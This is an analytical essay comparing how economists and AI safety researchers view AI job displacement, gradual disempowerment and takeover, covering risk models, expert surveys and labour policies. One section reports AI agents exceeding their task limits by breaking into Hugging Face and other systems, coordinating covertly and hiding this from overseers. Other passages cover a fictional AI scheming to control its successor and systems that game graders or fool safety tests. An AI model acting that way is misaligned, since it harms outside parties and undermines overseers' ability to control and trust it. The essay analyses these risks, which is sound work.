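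METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers more direct evidence that AI speeds up AI development. The Rundown AI reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, but it had no comparison group, and research with vaguer goals may have sped up less. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning.

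Faster research makes supervision harder, because people have more to check and less time to do it. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Unlike a mistake in a proof, a flaw in an AI system that trains other AI systems could spread to its successors. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports Anthropic's warning that occasional alignment failures might build on one another, becoming more common and harder to understand, until people lost control. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

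### AI 2027

The best-known account of how automated research could lead to a takeover is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story about an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI. In 2027 it builds a system that codes better than the best engineers, then one that outclasses human researchers, and its staff can no longer follow most of the work.

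The second system has learned to succeed at its tasks but not to share the company's aims. It plans to make the successor it is designing loyal to it rather than to the company. Researchers find evidence of this, someone leaks it, and in October 2027 a committee of officials and company leaders must decide whether to slow development. In one ending, the committee continues because a Chinese rival is close behind. The successor wins the government's trust, robots multiply, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone. In the other ending, the committee switches to AI whose reasoning people can read, and people stay in charge, though only a few have much influence over decisions.

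When the committee votes in AI 2027, AI has nearly ended the hiring of new programmers, but most people still have jobs. In the ending where humanity dies out, mass job losses come only after AI has gained the trust of the people who could have stopped it. Even then, workers hardly protest, because the AI manages the change so well. AI 2027 does not present 2027 as a certain date, but its order of events can be compared with what has happened so far.

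| Event | In *AI 2027* | In reality, by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes AI research about 1.5 times as fast | Early 2026 | METR put improvement at Anthropic at 1.9 times the historical rate in October, on a different measure |
| Junior programmers struggle to find work | Late 2026 | Young Americans have lost ground in exposed jobs since late 2022, though the cause is uncertain |
| AI could survive outside its developer's control | January 2027, though it doesn't try | Agents had left a test environment by July 2026, but did not survive independently |
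| AI outperforms the best programmers at all coding | March 2027 | OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone in October |
| Leaders consider slowing down | October 2027 | Heads of the main AI companies were calling for a slower pace by early October |
| AI replaces most workers | From 2028 | It has not |

The story was roughly right about the early acceleration of research. The first serious containment failure and the debate about slowing down came earlier than in the story, which is mildly encouraging because people have had an earlier warning. The systems that escaped in 2026 were also less capable than the one that escapes human control in the story. But a match on a few early events is weak evidence for the later ones, which depend on AI becoming far better than people at research and then deceiving them for months.

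### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents in a test at OpenAI gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spend six days on its premises investigating the agents' actions. The researchers published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

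The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They often recognised that breaking into a real company was outside their assignment. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing anyway. Another decided against deleting or restarting Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", but kept using the access it had. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful of roughly 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

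Anthropic's agents also broke into outside systems in 2026. According to Acemoglu's *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), the company blamed the agents' reckless willingness to do harm to finish a task. The security expert Bruce Schneier had warned since 2021 that AI would hack systems on its own and without malice. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026), he calls this potentially the most destabilising kind of AI hacking and writes that it requires no major breakthrough.

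These incidents support two parts of the takeover argument. Agents gained unintended access because it was useful for a task, as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. They also cooperated with one another and hid what they were doing from their overseers for days. They did these things despite knowing the rules, and none of it depended on people losing their jobs first.

The incidents are much weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. An agent that breaks into a server to pass a test may have no use for the server afterwards, whereas a takeover requires systems that hold on to power and defend it. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments, and the agents did not prevent this. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*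 (2026) says they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

OpenAI's response shows that developers can still correct their systems, but that slowing down is hard. The company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security. On 7 August it restricted its Astra model further, after preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, its reinforcement learning teams used 59 per cent less computing capacity on Astra-class models, but increased use on other models offset about 85 per cent of that drop.

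In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". A warning shot is a failure that alarms people without doing irreversible harm. It is reasonable to worry that more capable agents would leave less evidence. But these agents were caught partly because they were so reckless, and it is unclear whether developers will make agents more careful about causing harm or only better at hiding it.

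### Pleasing the grader

The agents' behaviour raises the question of what goals AI systems learn in training. Developers train these systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often another AI system, scores each attempt and training favours whatever scores well. A system could learn to be helpful or to do whatever the grader rewards, and the two usually look the same.

A system whose goal is a high score will behave well in any test that rewards good behaviour. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave when nobody was grading it, or when it could raise its score by interfering with the grader. If training produces such systems, Carlsmith's third premise becomes more plausible, because developers could easily mistake them for trustworthy ones.

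Producing answers that please a grader is still far from taking over. A system that pursues only a high score could even be easier to manage than one with secret long-term plans, because whoever sets the score can change what the system does. That advantage would disappear if the system could take control of the scoring.

### The sceptics

Some critics think the takeover argument wrongly assumes that an intelligent machine would want power. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 2018 that people seek dominance and resources because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. An intelligent machine would not have evolved that way, he argued, so it need not share these drives. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, sees no reason why anyone would build a desire for self-preservation into a robot, and does not expect AI to want control.

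This is a good answer to films about vengeful robots, but Omohundro's chess machine has no inherited drives either, and it keeps itself on in order to win. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same point about a robot that cannot fetch coffee if somebody switches it off. In a 2019 debate with Russell, LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to stay on once it had delivered the coffee, and that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

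The Hugging Face break-in partly supports both sides. The agents had limited tasks, as LeCun recommends, and showed no ambition beyond them, but they still broke into another company. One of their safeguards was an understanding of what was out of bounds, but most of the agents ignored it. Pinker also trusts engineers' habit of testing for safety to prevent an accidental catastrophe. OpenAI's engineers did tighten their controls, but only after the agents had escaped.

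In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a different reason for doubt. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject treating it like a separate species. They expect organisations to adopt it slowly and to give it important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. They also expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI, so high employment would itself be a safeguard.

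Gradual adoption should expose systems that are merely unreliable. It is less likely to expose one that behaves well because it expects a grader to reward it, and it does nothing to stop agents from taking access without permission. People who supervise AI also have to understand what it is doing, and the staff in *AI 2027* no longer do by the time their supervision matters.

The economist Daron Acemoglu accepts that AI systems misbehave but has a simpler explanation. He thinks companies train them to maximise imperfect measures such as user approval and test scores, which produces "distorted intelligence" that cheats, flatters and sounds too confident. Each new round of training for one skill may also make a system behave worse elsewhere, though he says nobody can be sure. He sees no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models would escape human control, and compares today's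 models to cars with impressive engines but faulty steering and brakes. He suspects that AI is becoming brittle and more likely to fail as people demand more of it.

If Acemoglu is right that AI is brittle, a takeover is less likely, because a system that keeps malfunctioning will struggle to carry out a long plan. But agents that coordinated a break-in for days were not very brittle, and by autumn AI was completing longer research tasks more often. In October Gans (2026), an economist at the University of Toronto, replied in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted. Safety researchers have worried about that combination since Bostrom imagined a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Gans has the stronger argument here. A badly chosen measure of success is one of the main ways AI could acquire a goal its makers did not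 intend, so Acemoglu's account is compatible with the takeover argument and explains its first step.

They also disagree about what to do. Acemoglu wants companies to use simpler measures that are harder to cheat, and to confine models to clearly defined areas such as legal work. Gans objects that such limits would have kept AI from most of the people who now use it and left experiments to a few firms. He would rather deal with problems as they arise, as people have learned to do with one another's faults. That approach suits mistakes that people can still respond to, such as the Hugging Face break-in, but nobody could correct a successful takeover.

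Acemoglu's proposal to keep AI within clearly defined areas has a gap. A model that worked only on AI research would meet that limit and put hardly anyone out of work, yet it could speed up the development of much more capable systems.

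## How do economists and safety researchers weigh the larger risk?

Economists who study human extinction usually take its probability as given and work out how much risk faster growth would justify, or how much people should pay to reduce that risk. Safety researchers focus more on estimating the probability itself. Neither method gives a firm answer. The acceptable chance of extinction in the best-known economic model can be one in three or only 4 per cent, depending on how much people would value being far richer. Estimates of the probability run from almost zero to near certainty. The median AI researcher in a large 2023 survey put it at 5 to 10 per cent, but the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

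### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent a year while people use it, but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. He made up the risk for illustration, and his growth rate is generous compared with American growth, which has averaged about 2 per cent a year for 150 years.

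To compare the gain with the risk, he values life using typical American estimates of about $250,000 per year of life, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. A 1 per cent chance of losing that value is equivalent to losing 6 per cent of a year's consumption. The 10 per cent gain is larger, so another year of AI is worth the risk. If the annual risk were 2 per cent, the equivalent loss would be 12 per cent, and people should never switch the AI on.

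As people get richer, they have less use for extra money, so life becomes worth more to them relative to consumption. They should stop using the AI when

v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, g is the growth rate and δ is the annual risk. Here g/δ is 10, so people should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption instead of six. How rich they would be by then depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

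If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. With today's consumption set at 1, v(c) is 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when c is about 55. At 10 per cent annual growth, that takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.01 × 40), or 67 per cent. People should therefore accept a one-in-three risk of extinction in return for consuming 55 times as much.

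If γ is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much satisfaction as the one before. Then v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 1.57, so people should use the AI for only four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 per cent. They should stop this early because satisfaction now has a ceiling, and even infinite consumption would make the average American only a sixth better off.

In a second model, people face the whole risk at once, on the day they adopt the AI. These are the largest risks that Jones finds worth taking:

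| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Medical progress matters far more than wealth when γ is 2 or 3. Cutting the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI only makes people richer, but can raise it above 90 per cent if AI also lengthens lives, because so many future people would benefit.

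Growiec and Prettner (2025) write in *The Economics of p(doom)* that most estimates of risk aversion put γ above 1, so the one-in-three result is probably too permissive. They find much lower limits than Jones, mainly because they put a much higher value on life. With growth of 30 per cent a year, they would accept an immediate extinction risk of only 0.28 per cent when γ is 1.5, and about 0.001 per cent when it is 2. Their results fit a starting level of consumption 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive. When γ is 1.5, that makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption, while Jones uses six. Few people behave as if their lives were worth that much, so Jones's limits are more believable.

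Jones acknowledges that his models leave out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Tom Houlden added this option in *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, along with growth from sources other than AI. The added growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk, since people would give up less by waiting. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Many people would disagree, because humanity can recover from losing 10 per cent of its population.

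The models measure the harm of extinction, but they count only deaths and consumption, so people's power over their own future has no value in them. If AI took control and kept everyone alive and rich, the outcome would count as a complete success in Jones's equations.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks what they should pay to make it safer. He starts with a rough calculation:

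spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

He assumes that the risk is 1 per cent and that spending 1 per cent more would reduce it by 0.01 per cent of its size. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, or 180 times annual consumption per person. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 by 180 gives 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8 per cent of GDP. This counts only people now alive.

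His full model gives a much higher figure, 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. He assumes that money can remove at most half the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Ten years at 15.8 per cent adds up to 1.58 years' GDP, which would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average was 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. In a third of them, the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

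These larger figures seem to come from a units error. At $10 million a life, cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 per person. But 1.58 years of consumption is about $88,000 per person, far more than the benefit is worth. The model measures spending in ten-year periods and the value of life in single years, which makes safety appear to cost a tenth of what it does.

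With consistent units, the same assumptions give quite different results. Selfish people should spend nothing at a 1 per cent risk, because spending is worthwhile only above about 2.4 per cent. At a 5 per cent risk, they should spend about 8 per cent of GDP a year. If they also cared about one future generation as large as their own, they should spend almost 3 per cent of GDP even at a 1 per cent risk. The case for spending large sums is still strong if survey estimates of the risk are roughly right, but it depends much more on those estimates than it would if Jones's figures were correct.

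Economists compare these results with what people have paid to avoid other dangers. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3 per cent of those infected. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They consider such analysis a better guide for democratic governments than appeals to the vast number of people who might live in future, which could justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now.

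### Multiplying premises

Safety researchers often estimate the probability of a catastrophe by splitting the path to it into steps. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith assigned a probability to each of his six premises about an AI takeover, assuming the earlier ones were true. His figures for the period to 2070 were 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 5 per cent. By 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

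Splitting the question into steps makes it easier to see where two people disagree, but small errors compound. If each of Carlsmith's first five figures were ten percentage points higher, the product would be 12 per cent instead of 5. People may also forget to assume, when estimating each step, that the earlier ones have happened. If companies had already deployed dangerous systems widely, that would suggest their safety checks were poor, so a later failure would be more likely than it seems now.

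A single chain of premises also covers only one route to disaster. Growiec and Prettner include two. In both, AI first becomes able to do all economically valuable work better than people (probability p₁) and then takes over the main decisions (p₂). Its goals may be wrong from the start (p₃). Or they may be right at first but go wrong later, in a system that does not let people correct it (p₄). The probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

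p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50 per cent, the two routes contribute 12.5 and 6.25 per cent, or about 19 per cent in total. Someone who is certain that such AI will arrive, but thinks a takeover and bad initial goals each have only a 30 per cent chance, gets almost the same total if p₄ is 50 per cent. Growiec and Prettner chose the inputs themselves and know of no survey of experts' estimates for them.

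Published estimates often differ because people are estimating different things. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many experts give no time frame, and that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or any existential catastrophe. It lists Paul Christiano at 46 per cent, which was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent. The paper also lists Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, at 10 to 20 per cent, while Growiec and Prettner report his estimate as 50 per cent.

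### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. Grace's team asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the version of the question. When the question specified the next hundred years, the mean was 14.4 per cent, well above the median because some respondents gave very high figures.

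Worried researchers might have been more willing to take part in the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the invitation did not mention risk, and that the median estimate was still 5 per cent among respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of machines smarter than people. This is good evidence that concern extends beyond safety specialists. But Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how the 5 per cent divides between extinction and disempowerment.

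The format in which researchers ask for a probability can greatly change the answer. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes an earlier survey in which people who answered in percentages gave human extinction by 2100 a median chance of 5 per cent. People who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of rare events, gave a figure of about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Grace replies that, as far as she knows, only one survey has found this effect, and that AI researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give figures similar to or slightly higher than those of other AI researchers. Even so, the 5 per cent figure is better evidence that many AI researchers take the danger seriously than it is of how large the danger is.

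Forecasts of automation in the same survey also depended on the wording of the question. AI Impacts asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the answers should have been close. But respondents gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second only by 2116. People may find it easier to imagine a machine doing any given task than replacing a surgeon or a priest altogether.

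AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the two sets of answers and gives a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. Those forecasts are now out of date, because respondents made them before AI agents could do long projects and prove major theorems. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

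Newer surveys tend to show higher expectations of AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes one in which half the respondents expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. The respondents had chosen to enter a forecasting exercise, and many resembled junior professionals in AI safety, so they do not represent the whole field.

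*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a regular survey of computer scientists, economists, other experts and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by spring 2026 the experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months before. They had reason to raise their expectations, because AI had reached a score on a hard programming test, at least on one set of its questions, years earlier than the median expert had predicted. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert in an earlier round predicted that the best score would reach 33 per cent by the end of 2030, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it on that set soon after the round closed.

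More than half the AI researchers in another recent survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Some prominent safety researchers have also become more alarmed. In September 2026 Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). That month, a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI could kill everyone above 10 per cent (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*).

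### Why the two fields differ

Most economists forecast wages, employment and output, and their headline figures are medians, which can hide a small chance of catastrophe. An economist who saw a 10 per cent chance of human extinction by 2050 could still give almost the same median forecast for labour force participation as a colleague who saw no chance. Safety researchers care most about the extreme outcomes that a median leaves out.

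The fields also look at different periods. If the risk of extinction were a steady 0.1 per cent a year, it would add up to 0.3 per cent over three years, 2.4 per cent by 2050 and 9.5 per cent over a century. An economist modelling 2030 could reasonably ignore a risk that a safety researcher considering the next hundred years would have to include.

Economists usually begin with base rates, meaning how often or how fast something has happened before, and expect AI to spread slowly because earlier technologies did. Extinction has no useful base rate, because humanity has never died out and has never shared the world with machines more capable than itself. Safety researchers rely instead on arguments about how such machines would behave. Those arguments can cover new situations, but they are harder to test and easier to get wrong. The break-ins of 2026 have made parts of them testable.

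The deepest disagreement is over whether AI is capital or an agent. In most economic models, AI is capital that produces more when its owners invest more, and it has no goals. A takeover cannot happen in such a model, however capable the AI becomes. Growiec and Prettner start with a standard growth model but let the AI choose how to use the economy's output once it is in charge. If it values something other than human consumption, people get nothing and die. Jones's model falls in between, since its AI has a chance of killing everyone but no goals that would explain why.

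Growiec and Prettner also argue that the fastest growth would require a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. If so, people could not have the greatest benefits without the risk. But people could set an AI system's aims and limits without approving each of its decisions, although researchers debating gradual disempowerment have not settled whether people would then stay in control.

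AI experts are similarly divided. Growiec and Prettner, citing the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), report that one camp sees AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The survey also found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry may also be more likely to read about them.

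Economists and safety researchers each leave out things that the other field studies. The best-known scenario model for 2030 excludes catastrophic risks and politics, and economists who model extinction seldom include a gradual loss of influence. Safety researchers who build their estimates from premises largely leave out what AI costs to run, how slowly firms adopt it and who would pay to keep people in charge. These omissions matter because high costs could delay a takeover, and competition could make companies hand over decisions sooner.

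### The statements of 2023 and 2026

In May 2023 the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included two leading AI scientists, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Three years later, economists led a similar effort. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released a statement on the economics of AI (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The signatories included Daron Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke (The Decoder), as well as the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic (Lichtenberg, Fortune, 2026). Within days, the statement had almost 1,800 endorsements (Forbes, 2026).

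| | 2023 statement | 2026 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Human extinction | An economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" |
| Time frame | None | AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years |
| Jobs | Not mentioned | Large-scale job displacement named as a risk |
| Benefits of AI | Not mentioned | Major gains in living standards |
| Who should act | Nobody in particular | Economists, policymakers and technology leaders |
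| What they should do | Make reducing the risk a global priority | Study the economics and build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" |
| Extinction or loss of control | Extinction only | Not mentioned |

Both groups worded their statements broadly enough for people with very different views to sign. The 2023 signatories did not have to agree on how likely extinction was or how it might happen, nor the 2026 signatories on how many jobs would disappear. The word "guardrails" in the 2026 statement could refer to unemployment insurance or to controls on dangerous AI. Neither statement mentions gradual disempowerment, which falls between the two subjects. The 2026 signatories come closest when they call for steering AI "in a direction that complements humans" (quoted in the Stone Center's *We Must Act Now*, 2026), because people whose work is still needed keep some bargaining power.

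### Working across the divide

Two of the 2026 statement's four organisers work at organisations that build advanced AI or study its safety. Anton Korinek, who helped write the scenarios for 2030, is working at Anthropic while on leave from the University of Virginia, and Tom Cunningham is a researcher at METR. Philip Trammell, who has written about whether human work will keep its value, has also modelled existential risk with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

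Aschenbrenner and Trammell suggest that humanity may be passing through a "time of perils", when it is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. As people get richer, they will pay more to protect their lives. Faster growth could therefore reduce the total risk by shortening the dangerous period. Growiec and Prettner point out that this only works if whoever is in charge notices the danger and responds. If AI with goals that nobody could correct had taken over, growth might only make the danger worse.

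Economists and safety researchers now agree more about how quickly AI could change things. Korinek said in July that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, but that AI "may give us only a few years". Acemoglu, who expected little from AI in 2024, now thinks it will probably displace 10 per cent of jobs within a decade, according to Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief*. Researchers in both fields also accept that a small chance of extinction can justify spending a lot, and that nobody can yet measure that chance well.

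Their views have shifted less on whether people could lose control of AI. Acemoglu signed the July statement and wants AI redirected to reduce its risks, but he remains sceptical that it would escape human control. Christiano thinks this could happen very soon.

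## Which policies address which risk?

Most proposals for dealing with AI's effect on work would replace lost income or help people find new jobs. They would do little to keep people in charge of their institutions, and nothing to stop an AI system from taking control. Safety testing and limits on the strongest systems could make a takeover less likely, but an AI system that passes every safety test can still put people out of work.

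| Policy | Job displacement | Gradual disempowerment | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining and wage insurance | Help while other jobs exist | Little effect | No effect |
| Universal basic income | Replaces some lost income | Could help or harm, since people depend on whoever pays | No effect |
| Shared ownership with votes | Provides income, but slowly | Helps if owners can enforce their votes | Little effect |
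| Taxes on capital or AI | Pay for support and may slow automation | Mixed, since governments come to rely on AI income | Little effect unless high enough to slow development |
| Keeping certain roles for people | Saves relatively few jobs | Helps if people can really refuse | Helps where people control weapons or power supplies |
| Measuring AI's role | Shows where people need help | Gives warning | Gives warning if it covers AI research |
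| Safety testing | Little effect, or speeds it up | Little effect | Helps if systems cannot fool the tests |
| Limits on the strongest systems | May delay it | Buy time | Help if all developers comply |

### Retraining

As it lowered tariffs in 1962, the United States Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance to offer training and extra income to workers who lost their jobs to imports. Leibenluft (2026) recounts in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* that officials rejected all 26 applications in the first six years. Later governments expanded the programme and cut it back several times, and Congress let it lapse in 2022.

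Evaluations of the programme disagree. In 2012 the research organisation Mathematica estimated that the programme cost society a net $53,802 per participant, largely because people earned little while they were training. But Mathematica followed participants for only four years, which included the Great Recession, and they may have differed from the unemployed workers in the comparison group.

*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, by the economist Benjamin Hyman, compares similar workers who got help or missed out depending on which government investigator handled their case, since some investigators approved far more applications than others. This makes its result more convincing than Mathematica's, because who took part depended largely on chance rather than motivation. In records of 300,000 workers, those who got help earned $50,000 more over ten years, even though they gave up roughly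 $10,000 while training. The yearly gain had vanished by the end of the decade.

The programme's greater failure was that it reached few people. Competition from China may have eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s, but fewer than 50,000 workers a year entered training between 2004 and 2006. At that rate, retraining 2 million people would take more than 40 years.

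Retraining also seems to help workers whose jobs are exposed to AI. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared trainees with similar people who received only job-search help. Trainees from highly exposed occupations earned about $1,000 more per quarter before 2020 and $3,000 more in 2022–2024. Most of the improvement came from moving into less exposed work, which is possible only while there is enough of it.

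Many workers exposed to AI may not need much help. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* scores occupations on how well their workers could cope with a job change. Of the 34.7 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 23.9 million are in occupations that score above the median. A government with limited money could start by helping the other 10.8 million.

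### Wage insurance

Wage insurance temporarily tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take one that pays less. Suppose a clerk who earned $45,000 can find only a $35,000 job. If the insurance covers half the difference, she gets an extra $5,000 a year and has less reason to wait for a better-paid job.

From 2009, the American trade programme offered displaced workers over 50 up to $10,000 in such payments. Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared people just above and below the age limit. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 per cent more likely to have a job during the first two years and earned about $18,000 more over four years, mainly because they found work sooner. The government recovered more than it spent.

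Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) recommends wage insurance, but notes that the evidence from Canada and Germany is less encouraging. The insurance also works only if workers can find other jobs. If AI lowered pay in every occupation, a temporary top-up would run out before wages recovered.

### Universal basic income

Because a universal basic income goes to everyone, it would still support people if there were no jobs left. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues) reports a trial that gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and a control group $50 a month. Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and their labour force participation was 3.9 percentage points lower. Excluding the payments, their income was about $1,800 a year lower than the control group's. Including the payments, it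 was about $9,600 a year higher.

Vivalt and colleagues found that the money did not help people find better jobs and improved their well-being only in the first year. The fall in work would matter less if machines did most of the work. A trial this small cannot show how a national scheme would affect taxes, prices or politics. Paying $1,000 a month to roughly 265 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or 11 per cent of GDP.

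### What economists and the public support

Karger and colleagues asked the participants in their survey about six policies:

| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour | Effect on participation in 2030, median economist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining worth up to $25,000 a year for two years | 71.8% | 78.5% | +0.5 points |
| Unemployment benefit of 75% of salary for up to 18 months | 62.3% | 64.0% | None |
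| Federal spending of 0.4% of GDP on AI research and infrastructure | 55.8% | 44.6% | None |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 47.9% | −2 points |
| Tax of $50 per megawatt-hour on heavy AI electricity users | 30.5% | 55.2% | None |
| Guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 57.1% | +1 point |

Economists preferred targeted help, while the public supported both targeted and broad measures. The two groups made similar economic forecasts, so different expectations about AI do not explain this. Economists liked the job guarantee least, even though they expected it to keep the most people in work. Many economists objected to the basic income because it would discourage work and require a 15 per cent value-added tax.

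The survey asked about support for each policy without specifying how fast AI would progress. Several economists doubted that labour market policies could keep up with rapid progress, so the 71.8 per cent who favour retraining do not necessarily think it would be enough if AI advanced quickly. None of the six policies is meant to prevent a loss of human control, and the extra spending on AI could make such a loss more likely by speeding up development.

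### Money without power

jesswhittles argues that a basic income would help people live within the present economic system, but would not give them power in a society where they have no jobs. Someone who lives on a government payment instead of a wage has no work to withhold. She may even be weaker than before, because the government no longer needs her taxes and she needs its money.

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of it to save money, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. In 2018 voters elected a governor who had promised to restore the full amount, but most dividends since then have been smaller than the old formula would have given. Alaskans kept some influence through their votes, not through the payment itself. If a less democratic government were the only source of most people's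 income, it could cut off anyone who protested.

A job guarantee has a similar weakness. It would give people something to do and perhaps some standing, but the government would not need the work if it had created the jobs only to employ them.

### Owning a share of the machines

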